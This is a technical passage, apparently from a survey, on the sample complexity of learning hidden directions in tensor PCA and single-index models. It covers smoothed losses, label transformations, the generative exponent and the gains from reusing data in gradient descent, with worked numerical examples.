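By a heuristic calculation, using R points reduces the number of samples required from d^(k−1) to about d^(k−1)·R^(−(k−2)/(k−1)). For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is a million samples with one point, 100,000 with a hundred points and 32,000 with a thousand. More than about d^((k−1)/2) points do not reduce the number further, because the remaining noise is shared across the whole sphere.

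Biroli and colleagues simulated the limit of infinitely many points for k = 3, in dimensions from 30 to 2,000. The threshold grew as d^(3/2), as predicted. The ordinary gradient descent phase succeeded from overlaps about a fifth below the level at which the theory guarantees no spurious maxima. The theory only gives an upper bound on the typical number of these maxima, and gradient descent can avoid some of those that exist.

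### Smoothing the loss of a neuron

Damian and colleagues transferred smoothing to single-index models and proved that it works for every p ≥ 3. Their algorithm is one-pass SGD with one change. For each new example (x, y), the learner averages the correlation loss 1 − y·σ(u′·x) over random neighbours of u,

u′ = (u + λq)/√(1 + λ²),

where q is a random unit vector perpendicular to u and λ is the smoothing radius. It then takes the usual step on this average. No sampling of neighbours is necessary, since the distribution of q·x depends only on the length of the part of x perpendicular to u. The average is therefore a function of u·x and the length of x.

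The best radius is λ = d^(1/4), which is 5.6 for d = 1,000. The "neighbours" are then about 80 degrees away from u.

To see what smoothing does to the signal, take p = 3. A neighbour has overlap (m + λ·q·w)/√(1 + λ²) with w, where q·w is positive as often as negative and its square is about 1/d on average. For large λ, the average of the neighbour's cubed overlap is about

(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³.

The signal is the slope in m, which smoothing changes from 3m² to 3(m² + λ²/d)/λ³. At a random start m² is 1/d, so smoothing reduces the signal from 3/d to about 3/(λd), a factor of λ.

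The noise shrinks much more. The gradient on one example is a coefficient times x, so its length is about √d times the size of that coefficient. Without smoothing, the coefficient is y·σ′(u·x). Smoothing replaces σ′(u·x) with its average over neighbours of u and divides by about λ, because a small change in u moves each neighbour only 1/λ as far. The terms in the average largely cancel, since σ′ has mean zero for p ≥ 2 and the projections u′·x vary from one neighbour u′ to another.

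The Hermite identity for two directions gives the size of what remains. The lowest Hermite term of σ′ has degree p − 1, so the mean square of the average is roughly the (p − 1)-th power of the overlap between two random neighbours. That overlap is about 1/λ², plus a random term of size 1/√d. While 1/λ² is larger than the random term, the average has size λ^(−(p−1)), and the noise as a whole shrinks by a factor of λ^p. Beyond λ = d^(1/4), the random term is larger and further smoothing does not help.

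For p = 3 and d = 1,000, the noise shrinks by a factor of about 180 and the signal by a factor of 5.6, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves 32-fold.

The sample count follows from the growth law for one-pass SGD. With the best step size, each example raises the overlap by about the squared signal-to-noise ratio divided by m. For p = 3 this is m³/d without smoothing. With smoothing it is λ⁴/(d³m) while m is below λ/√d, and m³/d after that. The first stretch takes d²/(2λ²) examples and the second takes the same number, so the total is d²/λ². For general p it is

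d^(p−1)·λ^(4−2p),

which equals d^(p/2) at λ = d^(1/4). For p = 3 and d = 1,000, this is 32,000 examples instead of 500,000. The first stretch ends at an overlap of 0.18, which is also what the partial trace reaches with d^(3/2) samples.

When p is even, the signals from neighbours on opposite sides of the equator cancel, except for a remainder proportional to m. The overlap then grows exponentially from its starting value, and the sample count is the same up to a logarithmic factor.

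The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a known link and positive initial overlap. Once the overlap is close to 1, the learner turns off smoothing and decays the step size. Another d/ε examples then reduce the expected loss to ε. The rate d^(p/2) matches a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through noisy correlations.

Damian and colleagues tested the rate in dimensions from 256 to 8,192, using the Hermite polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5 as link functions. They counted the examples needed to raise the squared overlap from 1/d to 0.5, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and fitted a power of d to the results.

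| p | Exponent of d without smoothing | Predicted with smoothing | Fitted | Predicted saving at d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90-fold |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 8,000-fold |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 740,000-fold |

The fits cover a 32-fold range of d, which is enough to rule out the unsmoothed exponents. These links have a single Hermite term, so the experiment does not test links that mix several degrees.

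Letting λ go to infinity on the whole data set recovers the partial trace here as well. The neighbours then cover the sphere evenly, and the smoothed loss is a constant plus a linear term u·ḡ/λ and a quadratic term in u of size 1/λ², where ḡ is the gradient of the unsmoothed loss averaged over the sphere. For odd p, gradient descent converges to −ḡ rescaled to length one, which is the partial trace estimate. For even p, ḡ is zero, and gradient descent converges to the leading eigenvector that the partial trace gives.

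Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, used the same principle to train a two-layer network. They randomly perturb the neurons' weights and transform the labels. Their theorem replaces p with the smallest exponent that any such transformation can produce. For the two-humped link z²e^(−z²), where this exponent is 4, their simulations needed about d² samples, as predicted.

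The perturbation can also exploit prior knowledge about w. If w has only s non-zero coordinates, with s much smaller than √d, a perturbation suited to sparse vectors reduces the number of samples needed to about s^p. With p = 4, d = 1,000 and s = 10, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million.

### Averaging a path that stays at the equator

Wei and colleagues keep the same loss but output the average position of a long Langevin run at high temperature. They proved that this works for single-index models as well as tensor PCA, with the gradient computed on the full data set.

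Their proof compares the path with a purely random motion on the sphere, driven by the same noise but without the gradient. The random motion forgets its position after a time of about 2/d, so the effect of a push from the gradient also fades after about that time. The two paths therefore stay close together, and their difference at any moment reflects only the most recent pushes. Over a long run the random motion averages to zero, which leaves

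average position ≈ −(2ε/d)·ḡ,

where ε is the strength of the gradient relative to the noise and ḡ is the gradient averaged over the sphere. For even p, ḡ vanishes, and the average of u·uᵀ is I/d plus a small multiple of wwᵀ and some noise. The sample counts are the same as for tensor PCA. Averaging needs about d^(p/2) samples, with p/2 rounded up, and for odd p a further run of one-pass SGD from the average removes the rounding.

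The drawback is a long running time. For p = 3, the average position has length at most about 1/d², or 10⁻⁶ for d = 1,000. An average of N independent random unit vectors has length about 1/√N, so the random part shrinks to 10⁻⁶ only after about d⁴ = 10¹² independent positions. In general, the proof needs about d^(2p−2) independent positions for odd p and d^(2p) for even p. For p = 4 and d = 1,000 that is 10²⁴, and every step of the run requires a gradient over the full data set. Das and Schramm's version needs equally long runs.

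These results came as a surprise because theorists had expected Langevin dynamics to fail. In *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA* (2018), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that gradient descent and Langevin dynamics recover w quickly from a random start when n is well above d^(k−1). Below that, they proved that Langevin dynamics takes at least e^(d^c) time, for some c > 0, from certain starting distributions. Das and Schramm point out that those distributions depend on the noise in the tensor, which makes them closer to a worst case than to a uniformly random start.

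Random starts seemed unlikely to work because random motion counteracts the gradient. The gradient raises the overlap m at a rate proportional to √(n/d)·m^(k−1), while random motion pulls the position back towards the equator, lowering the overlap at a rate proportional to m. The overlap therefore grows only if m^(k−2) is above about √(d/n), which is also the condition for power iteration to succeed. The averaging results are consistent with this, since the position in Wei and colleagues' runs stays near the equator and only its average points along w.

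In a companion paper, Das and Schramm extend the method from the sphere to hidden vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√d. They replace Langevin dynamics with Glauber dynamics, which updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. Averaging followed by a second run at a lower temperature again recovers w at the d^(k/2) threshold.

### Does ordinary minibatch SGD smooth by itself?

SGD on small batches is already noisy, and Damian and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that this noise produces the same averaging on its own. They argued that over short periods the noise spreads the weights around their current position, by an amount set by the ratio of step size to batch size. Over longer periods, SGD would then follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, and with a well-chosen ratio it would need only d^(p/2) samples.

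Wei and colleagues gave a more specific version for SGD that draws one example at a time, with replacement, from a fixed data set. If the noise in the gradient of a single example were equally strong in every direction, SGD with step size η would behave like Langevin dynamics with ε = 1/η. They ran this SGD at d = 100 with 10·d² samples for p = 3 and 4, and 10·d³ for p = 5. The weights stayed near the equator, but their average converged to w for p = 3 and 5. For p = 4, the leading eigenvector of the averaged u·uᵀ converged to w. With a smaller step size, the runs looked more like noiseless gradient descent.

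Nobody has proved the conjecture. The noise in real SGD comes from the same examples that define the loss, so it is not equally strong in every direction. Even without any signal, the weights would settle into a distribution that depends on the data instead of spreading evenly over the sphere. A proof has to separate that effect from the drift towards w. The experiments use a single value of d, so they cannot show how the number of samples needed grows with d.

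Reusing the data seems essential to the conjecture, because Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound of about d^(p−1) steps applies to one-pass SGD. Chen and colleagues calculated that larger batches of fresh examples do not help either. At a random start, the gradient averaged over n fresh examples has an overlap of about √(n/d^p) with w, which exceeds a random vector's overlap of 1/√d only when n is above d^(p−1).

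### Starting from a spectral estimate

The learner can also avoid starting near the equator by computing a rough estimate with an eigenvector method and running gradient descent from there. This is common in phase retrieval, where p = 2 and an eigenvector method like Mondelli and Montanari's already achieves weak recovery once n/d is large enough.

For p = 2, a spectral start mainly saves steps. Gradient descent on the full data set multiplies a small overlap by a roughly constant factor per step, so the overlap grows from 1/√d to a constant in a number of steps proportional to log d. If the factor is 1.5 and d = 1,000, this takes eight or nine steps. From a spectral start, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy does not grow with d.

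Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, derived equations for gradient descent from a spectral start, in the limit where n and d grow with their ratio fixed. The equations give the exact limiting joint distribution of the coordinates of w and of the estimate after any fixed number of steps. Earlier equations of this kind required a start independent of the data, but a spectral estimate depends on the data. The earlier equations apply to a random start, but only for a number of steps that doesn't grow with d, and gradient descent from a random start needs about log d steps just to leave the equator.

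Chen and Shen also determined where gradient descent ends up, including its final error when the labels are noisy. This result assumes that, within a constant number of steps, gradient descent enters a region where the loss curves upward in every direction and then stays there. They verified this assumption for noiseless phase retrieval when n/d is large enough, using a squared loss that ignores examples with very large labels or outputs. They did not show that it holds down to the weak-recovery threshold of d/2 measurements.

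## Can transforming the labels make a hard direction easy?

The link z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, so the partial trace and smoothed SGD both need about d^(3/2) examples to find its hidden direction. Both methods average the label y times a function of x. A learner can transform y first, and for this link a crude transformation removes the difficulty.

Since y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2. Likewise y + 2 = (z + 2)(z − 1)², so the label is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. Let T(y) be the sign of y when |y| is above 2, and 0 otherwise. Then

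E[T(y)·z] = 2·∫₂^∞ z·φ(z) dz = 2φ(2) ≈ 0.108,

where φ is the Gaussian density. The average of T(y)·x therefore points along w, although the average of y·x has mean zero.

Only 4.6% of examples have a non-zero T(y), so the squared length of the noise in the average is 0.046·d/n. The squared signal is 0.0117, and the two are equal at n ≈ 3.9d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the overlap is about 0.85, and it comes from the roughly 455 examples with large labels.

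Cubing the labels also works, since E[y³·z] = 324. It lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, yet it preserves all the information in the labels because it is one-to-one. The exponent therefore measures the difficulty of one way of using the labels, not how much they reveal about w. The table compares four choices for d = 1,000.

| Transformed label | E[T(y)·z] | Examples at which signal equals noise |
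|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | never |
| y³ | 324 | 111,000 |
| sign of y if \|y\| > 2, otherwise 0 | 0.108 | 3,900 |
| E[z \| y] | 0.67 | 1,500 |

Cubing the labels is inefficient because a few huge labels dominate the average. It still matters because some gradient methods produce powers of the label automatically, as Tsiolis and colleagues point out.

### Inverse regression

The method in the last row of the table weights each input by the mean projection among examples with the same label. That weight comes from *inverse regression*, the study of how x is distributed given y. Only the distribution of z changes with the label, so any change in the distribution of x reveals w.

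Under the link σ(z) = z³ − 3z, the projections −0.35, −1.53 and 1.88 all produce a label of 1. Their probabilities are proportional to φ(z)/|σ′(z)|, because where the link is steeper, a smaller range of inputs gives labels close to 1. The probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%, so the mean projection given this label is −0.44. As the label rises past 2, the mean jumps from close to −1, where the link has a flat peak, to 2, because only one projection remains.

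So E[z | y] is negative for labels between 0 and 2 and positive above 2. Weighting the inputs by y makes the contributions from these two ranges cancel exactly, while weighting them by E[z | y] gives both contributions the same sign.

Li's 1991 slicing method does this without knowing the link. In the version that *Conditional regression for single-index models* (2020) describes, the learner divides the range of labels into slices and computes the average input μ in each slice. It then sums the matrices μμᵀ, weighting each by the fraction of examples in its slice, and takes the leading eigenvector as the estimate of w. Each slice average has expected value E[z | slice]·w, so as the slices get finer, the eigenvalue along w approaches the average of E[z | y]², which is 0.67 for the link z³ − 3z. Duan and Li proved in *Slicing Regression* (1991) that the error of this kind of estimate falls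 as 1/√n.

### The generative exponent

Slice averages reveal nothing when z has mean zero at every label, as in phase retrieval. The natural next step is to look at higher moments of z given y. Define

ζ_k(y) = E[He_k(z) | y].

The *generative exponent* p* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which ζ_k is nonzero with positive probability over the labels. Damian and colleagues introduced it in their 2024 paper on computational-statistical gaps and proved that it is the smallest information exponent that transforming the labels can produce.

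The proof is short. Averaging first over examples with the same label gives

E[T(y)·He_k(z)] = E[T(y)·ζ_k(y)].

If ζ_k is zero everywhere, no transformation T produces a signal of degree k. If it is not, the choice T = ζ_k gives E[ζ_k(y)²], which is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this choice also gives the largest possible signal relative to the size of the transformed labels. The strength of the best signal is

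λ² = E[ζ_k(y)²]/k!, with k = p*,

a number between 0 and 1. For z³ − 3z, it is the 0.67 above.

Leaving the labels unchanged is an allowed transformation, so p* is never larger than p. Further processing the labels, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot lower p*, and a one-to-one transformation does not change it. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the labels also leaves p* unchanged, but it reduces λ.

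| Label | p | p* |
|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| He_k(z), k odd | k | 1 |
| He_k(z), k even | k | 2 |
| zξ, with ξ independent Gaussian noise | ∞ | 2 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

### Polynomial links

For polynomials, p* is 2 if the polynomial is even, meaning σ(−z) = σ(z), and 1 otherwise. We can see why by keeping only the examples whose labels lie in a narrow band around a very large value R. If the polynomial has odd degree, these labels come from a single interval of z far from zero, so the mean of z is not zero. If it has even degree, they come from two intervals, one on each side of zero. When the polynomial is even, these intervals mirror each other and the mean of z is zero, but z² is far above 1 on both. When the polynomial has even degree but is not even, some choice of band gives intervals that do not mirror each other and a non-zero mean.

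Transforming the labels can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For He₁₀, the partial trace on the original labels needs about d⁵ examples, while a method that uses transformed labels needs a number proportional to d.

Chen and Meka (2020), in *Learning Polynomials of Few Relevant Dimensions*, found a near-linear method four years before the generative exponent had a name. Their transformation keeps examples with large labels, through the matrix

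M = (1/n) Σ 1(|y_i| > τ)(x_i x_iᵀ − I),

where 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Large labels tend to come from large projections, so the kept inputs are more spread out along w than in other directions. For z³ − 3z and τ = 2, the eigenvalue along w is 4φ(2) ≈ 0.22.

A fixed formula such as squaring the labels doesn't work for every link. It works for z², but for z² − 3 the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) is exactly zero. Chen and Meka proved that for each degree s, a single threshold τ gives an eigenvalue bounded away from zero for every polynomial of that degree with variance 1.

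The eigenvector has error ε after a number of examples proportional to d/ε². To improve on the 1/ε² dependence, Chen and Meka then alternate between fitting the polynomial's coefficients with the direction fixed and moving the direction by SGD with the coefficients fixed. The two stages together use about d·log²(1/ε) examples, times a power of log d that grows with the polynomial's degree. For polynomials in several hidden directions, the first stage finds the directions one at a time.

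Their theorem assumes noiseless labels. The first stage can tolerate some noise, but the error cannot shrink this quickly when the labels are noisy. The proof also gives no explicit value for the constant in front of d, and Chen and Meka expect the eigenvalue to be as small as 2^(−Cs²) for the worst polynomials of degree s, where C is a constant. For high degrees, the number of examples may therefore be impractical even though it is linear in d.

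### Phase retrieval with preprocessed labels

For the link z², both exponents are 2, and no transformation can lower them. A bounded transformation still helps, because the raw labels are unbounded and it keeps a single large one from outweighing the signal. With d = 1,000 and n = 5,000 examples, the largest raw label is usually about 14. That example adds about 14·d/n = 2.8 to the average of y(xxᵀ − I) in the direction of its input, while the signal along w is only 2. At a fixed ratio n/d, the largest label grows like log d, so a single example eventually outweighs the signal as d increases.

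Mondelli and Montanari chose the transformation that lets the eigenvector method succeed with the fewest examples. The resulting threshold is

n/d = 1/E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

The threshold's denominator is the mean square of ζ₂, so for an even link the threshold is finite only if p* = 2. For noiseless phase retrieval, z² − 1 is a function of the label and its mean square is 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

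One transformation has the lowest threshold, but another gives a larger overlap with the hidden direction once n is above that threshold. *Optimal Spectral Initialization for Signal Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (2018) constructs, under a mild condition, the transformation that gives the largest overlap at each ratio n/d. Below the threshold, no transformation gives the eigenvector method an overlap that persists as n and d grow.

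### Links that no transformation can help

The two-humped link z²e^(−z²) has p* = 4 because knowing the label doesn't change the first three moments of z but does change the fourth. For example, a label of 0.2 comes from |z| = 0.51 with probability 68% and from |z| = 1.59 with probability 32%. The average of z² is then 0.68·0.26 + 0.32·2.54, which is 1 apart from rounding, the same as without the label. This holds at every label because each one comes from an inner pair of projections with z² < 1 and an outer pair with z² > 1. For this link, their probabilities are inversely proportional to |z² − 1|, so the average of z² − 1 is zero. The first and third moments are zero by symmetry. At a label of 0.2, the average of z⁴ is 2.1, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian.

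Mondelli and Montanari had earlier given an example with labels of ±1. Damian and colleagues proved that for every k there is a smooth, bounded link with p* = k. Their construction relies on p* depending only on which projections share a label. For each label, they need a few projections and probabilities that together match the first k − 1 moments of a Gaussian. For k = 3, projections of 0 and ±√3 with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 have mean 0 and variance 1. The construction starts from points close to these, since at the exact values the third moment would also match. A differential equation then moves the points as the label changes while keeping the first k − 1 moments matched.

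Such links need precise tuning. For example, the link z²e^(−cz²) has exponent 2 for every positive c except c = 1. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian and colleagues proved more generally that, for noiseless labels, almost every linear change of the inputs brings the exponent down to 2 or less, even with several hidden directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) calls links with p* above 2 "extremely fine-tuned".

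A tuned link still indicates how nearby links behave at realistic dimensions. For c = 1.1, the average of y(z² − 1) is only −0.011, so the constant in front of d is large. Noise can have a similar effect. According to the 2026 paper, fast methods can still learn some links with p* = 2 under heavy noise, while for others a gap appears between fast methods and exhaustive search.

### An estimator for every exponent

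The 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues also gives an algorithm that works for any p*:

1. Replace each label y by T(y), a truncated and rescaled version of ζ_k(y) with k = p*. It lies between −1 and 1.
2. On half of the examples, get a first estimate from the partial trace of the average of T(y)·He_k(x).
3. If k is at least 3, run about log d steps of power iteration, each on a fresh batch half the size of the one before.
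4. Run one last step on a quarter of the examples.

The batches can shrink because each step at least doubles the overlap until it reaches a constant, and doubling the overlap cuts the number of examples needed for the next step by a factor of at least four. As with the partial trace, the learner need not build the tensor. Contracting He_k(x) with k − 1 copies of the current estimate v gives

x·He_(k−1)(v·x) − (k − 1)·v·He_(k−2)(v·x),

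which takes on the order of d operations per example. The total running time is about d^(p*/2 + 1).

The algorithm reaches a squared overlap of 1 − ε² from about

d^(p*/2)/λ² + d/(λ²ε²)

examples, up to constants and logarithms of λ. For p* of 1 or 2 this is proportional to d, and for larger p* it matches the paper's lower bounds for two broad classes of algorithms. Any method designed for the information exponent can follow the transformation in the same way. Wei and colleagues, for instance, assume that the learner has already applied it, so that p and p* coincide.

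For even p* of 4 or more, Damian and colleagues also calculated the constant in the sample threshold for the partial-trace matrix. With p* = 4, the matrix's leading eigenvalue separates from the noise at n = d²/(12λ²). For the two-humped link, λ² is about 0.23, so the threshold is about 0.36·d², or 360,000 examples for d = 1,000. Their proof covers the eigenvalues, and simulations with d = 4,096 confirmed that the eigenvector behaves as predicted. More computing time can lower this constant, since a learner can combine several examples into a higher-order tensor before taking the partial trace.

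### When the link is unknown

The algorithm only needs a transformation whose correlation with ζ_k is not close to zero, and a random choice nearly always satisfies this. It does not need the best transformation, which depends on the joint distribution of z and y that a learner usually does not know.

Damian and colleagues take a random combination of the first M polynomials in y,

Ψ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_Mφ_M(y),

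where θ is a random unit vector and the polynomials φ_l are orthonormal under the distribution of the labels. The learner can estimate that distribution from the labels alone, a one-dimensional problem. The correlation of Ψ with ζ_k is the inner product of θ with a fixed vector, so it vanishes only if θ lies exactly perpendicular to that vector. The chance that it falls below a fraction δ/(4√M) of that vector's length is at most δ. For z³ − 3z, a random combination of y, y² and y³ already works unless the coefficient of y³ is zero.

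If p* is also unknown, the learner can try every degree up to a cap, as in Dudeja and Hsu's method. Not knowing the link makes the constant worse but doesn't change the power of d.

The result still assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the cap is at least p*, and that polynomials of degree at most M can express part of ζ_k. If nearly all of ζ_k lies in higher degrees, the random transformation has almost no correlation with it, and the constant becomes very large.

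## What does gradient descent gain from reusing data?

Transforming the labels can make a hard direction easy to learn, but the learner has to choose a transformation and apply it. Gradient descent can produce such a transformation without any change to the loss if it uses the same example for two steps in a row, because the first step makes the neuron's output on that example depend on the label.

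### Two steps on one example

Take a neuron σ(u·x) trained on the correlation loss, and write s = u·x for its input on an example (x, y). The first step changes u to u + η·y·σ′(s)·x, where η is the step size. Taking the inner product with x shows that s moves to

s + η|x|²·y·σ′(s).

The squared length |x|² is about d. A step of size η = c/d barely changes u, but it shifts s by about c·y·σ′(s), which does not shrink as d grows. The shift on any other example is smaller by a factor of about √d, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

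The second step on the same example moves u along x by η times

y·σ′(s + c·y·σ′(s)) = y·σ′ + c·y²·σ′σ″ + (c²/2)·y³·(σ′)²σ‴ + …,

with all derivatives on the right taken at s. One-pass SGD has only the first term. The others contain powers of the label, as if the learner had transformed the labels first.

For the link z³ − 3z, the squared label is

(z³ − 3z)² = He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6.

The square's lowest non-constant term has degree 2, so squaring lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. Cubing lowers it to 1. The table shows each term's average contribution along w when the neuron also has the link z³ − 3z. The last column uses d = 1,000, c = 0.003 and a random start with m = 0.032.

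| Term | Exponent | Average component along w | At a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3 | 18m² | 0.018 |
| y² | 2 | 1,296·c·m | 0.12 |
| y³ | 1 | 17,496·c² | 0.16 |

The signal is 17 times larger than in one-pass SGD, while the noise in the step grows by only about 60%. The y³ term also pushes u towards w when the overlap is zero or negative, cases in which one-pass SGD stalls.

The expansion needs an activation with non-zero higher derivatives, but a kink can have the same effect. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when s is positive and 0 otherwise. If s is positive and the label is negative enough, the first step pushes s below zero, and the example then has zero gradient in the second step. Large negative labels therefore contribute less to the total update than large positive ones. For z³ − 3z, this imbalance breaks the exact cancellation that makes the average of y·x zero.

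### Two steps on one batch

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed this effect for gradient descent on one batch of n examples, with n proportional to d. For z³ − 3z, the component along w of the average gradient at a random start vanishes as d grows, so after one step u is still nearly perpendicular to w. The neuron's output on a fresh example therefore gives no information about the label. On the training examples, however, the first step makes s depend on y. They call this *hidden progress*, and the second step turns it into overlap with w.

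A batch is harder to analyze than a single example. Each of the other examples, of which there are about d, shifts s by an amount of order 1/√d with a random sign, so their total is of the same order as the shift from the example's own label. To control this total, Dandi and colleagues used *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from statistical physics that replaces the many coupled examples with one random process for a typical example.

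They proved that two steps achieve weak recovery for any fixed ratio n/d if some polynomial F of the label satisfies E[F(y)·z] ≠ 0. The theorem assumes a smooth activation and a suitable step size and weight decay. In simulations with d = 5,000, n = 15,000 and the target z³ − 3z, gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron reached a clear overlap with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch. With a fresh batch of 15,000 examples at every step, it learned nothing.

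This result disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reusing a batch could not lower the sample requirement below about d^(p/2). For z³ − 3z that bound would be d^(3/2), but the two-step method needs only a multiple of d samples.

Even links, where σ(−z) = σ(z), are the exception. Every function of the label is then also even in z, so E[F(y)·z] is zero for every F. Dandi and colleagues proved that for these links, with n proportional to d, the weights learned by gradient descent stay nearly perpendicular to w for any fixed number of steps. In their simulations, gradient descent failed on He₄ with or without reuse. The y² term can still help with even links, but it only multiplies the existing overlap, so growing the overlap from 1/√d to a constant takes a number of steps that increases with log d.

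### From two steps to a trained network

Two groups extended the result to longer training and all polynomial links at about the same time. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, process one example at a time. They compute the gradient at u, take a trial step of size about 1/d, compute the gradient there on the same example, and apply this second gradient to the original u. This is called the extragradient method. Taking the trial step in the opposite direction gives sharpness-aware minimisation, which some practitioners use to train deep networks.

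Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that this method reaches weak recovery from about d examples if some polynomial of the labels has exponent 1, and from about d(log d)² if the lowest exponent among such polynomials is 2. Every polynomial link falls into one of these cases. Their guarantee holds for about half of random starts, so a learner would train several neurons. In their simulations, one-pass SGD took about d² steps on He₃ and about d³ on He₄, while the two-gradient version took about d and d log d steps, respectively.

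Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, extended the analysis to show that the trained network predicts well. They prove that a two-layer network trained on squared error learns any polynomial single-index target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The main step is to show that for every polynomial link of degree q, some power of the label has exponent at most 2, and exponent 1 if the link is not even. The bound on the required power depends on q and, for links that are not even, on the size of their odd part.

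Their procedure is SGD with several changes:

- **Layers.** They train the hidden weights first with fixed output weights, then fix the hidden weights and fit the output weights on new data.
- **Batches.** Each minibatch serves for two consecutive steps, after which they draw a new one.
- **Output weights.** These are tiny during the first stage. The network's output is then close to zero, the squared error behaves like the correlation loss, and each neuron evolves independently of the others.
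- **Activations.** Each neuron has its own polynomial activation with random Hermite coefficients. The fraction of neurons with useful coefficients falls exponentially with q but does not depend on d.
- **Step size.** It is of order 1/d, up to logarithmic factors, so that the first step on a batch shifts each neuron's input by a noticeable amount.
- **Interpolation.** After each pair of steps, they move the weights most of the way back to where they were before the pair.

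The last change solves a problem specific to reuse. Rescaling the weights to length one reduces the overlap in proportion to the square of the step. In one-pass SGD, a smaller η fixes this because the signal shrinks only in proportion to η. With reuse, the signal from the y³ term is proportional to η³, so it shrinks faster than the lost overlap. Keeping 1% of the movement instead of reducing η divides the signal by 100 and the lost overlap by 10,000.

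Reaching a prediction error of ε² takes about d/ε² + 1/ε⁸ examples in total, times logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with q. Lee and colleagues also ran a more ordinary experiment, training 1,024 ReLU neurons on the target He₃. Gradient descent on a single fixed batch, with step size 1/d and 16,384 steps, reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD with batches of eight did not reach weak recovery even with more than d² examples. This setup is quite different from the theorem's algorithm, which suggests that the benefit of reusing data does not depend on all of that algorithm's special changes.

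For non-polynomial links, Lee and colleagues proved a rate of about d^(p*−1), where p* is the generative exponent, or about d when p* is 1 or 2. This is the one-pass rate with p replaced by p*.

### How large must the first step be?

The powers of y are multiplied by powers of c = ηd, so they matter only if the first step is large enough. In the table above, the y² term overtakes the y term when c exceeds m/72, or about 0.0004 at a random start with d = 1,000. Since m starts at about 1/√d, the threshold for η falls as d^(−3/2).

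Tsiolis and colleagues worked out how the sample requirement depends on this step size. In their version, the first step on each example has size η and the second has its own size, which they set as large as the analysis permits. For z³ − 3z, their result is that the number of examples needed is about

min(d², d/c²),

up to constants and logarithms. With c below the threshold, the method needs as much data as one-pass SGD. Above it, every tenfold increase in c reduces the requirement a hundredfold, until c reaches a constant and the requirement is about d. They proved both that this many steps are enough and that fewer are not, for activations whose Hermite coefficients have the right signs. In general, each power of the label gives its own sample count, and the smallest count wins. Making the step larger can therefore switch the method from one power to another.

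Their alternating method, which updates the output weight before the hidden weights, has a similar transition. For z³ − 3z, it occurs when the output-weight step size is about d^(−1/2). In a simulation with d = 50, the number of examples needed stayed flat up to a threshold step size, then fell as one over the step size squared.

The analysis covers a fixed number of steps on each example before moving on. It is less clear what happens when gradient descent takes tiny steps but returns to the same data thousands of times. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best upper bounds for gradient flow, the limit of tiny steps, still depend on the information exponent even though gradient flow continually reuses the whole data set, but this could be a weakness of the proofs. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on a fixed data set to build up the same dependence between s and y, and Arnaboldi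 and colleagues expect the same of ordinary training over several epochs (full passes through the data). They argue that a step on one example hardly changes what an earlier step added along another example's input, because the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

Proving this means tracking how each step depends on earlier visits to the same example. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) studies this setting for standard minibatch SGD on a fixed data set. Because examples are reused, the equations for the dynamics contain integrals over the whole past path, whereas in one-pass SGD the next step depends on the past only through the current weights.

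### Reusing an example at many nearby weights

When p* is 3 or more, Lee and colleagues' rate of d^(p*−1) is well above the d^(p*/2) that the partial trace achieves on transformed labels. Chen and colleagues close this gap by evaluating each example at many perturbed copies of the weights. Each iteration of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a fresh batch of about d^(p*/2) examples.
2. Make L noisy copies of every neuron. Each copy is a random unit vector plus d^(−1/4) times the neuron's current weights, rescaled to length one.
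3. Compute the gradient for every copy on every example, using a loss that transforms the labels, and average over copies and examples.
4. Rescale this average to length one and take a large step along it.

The copies are about 80 degrees from the current weights, the same angle as in Damian and colleagues' smoothed loss, and this reduces the noise for the same reason. The overlap grows by at least a constant factor per iteration, so about log d iterations are enough. The total number of examples is about d^(p*/2), or d when p* is 1, up to logarithms. For p* = 4 and d = 1,000, this is about a million examples, compared with a billion at the rate d^(p*−1).

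This gain requires more computing time. The theorem uses L of about d^((p*+1)/2) copies, or 32 million in this example, and about 3·10¹³ gradient evaluations in total. Chen and colleagues note that one can also see the copies as neurons of a very wide network, divided into groups whose members share their gradients. The extra width then lets the network search many directions in parallel.

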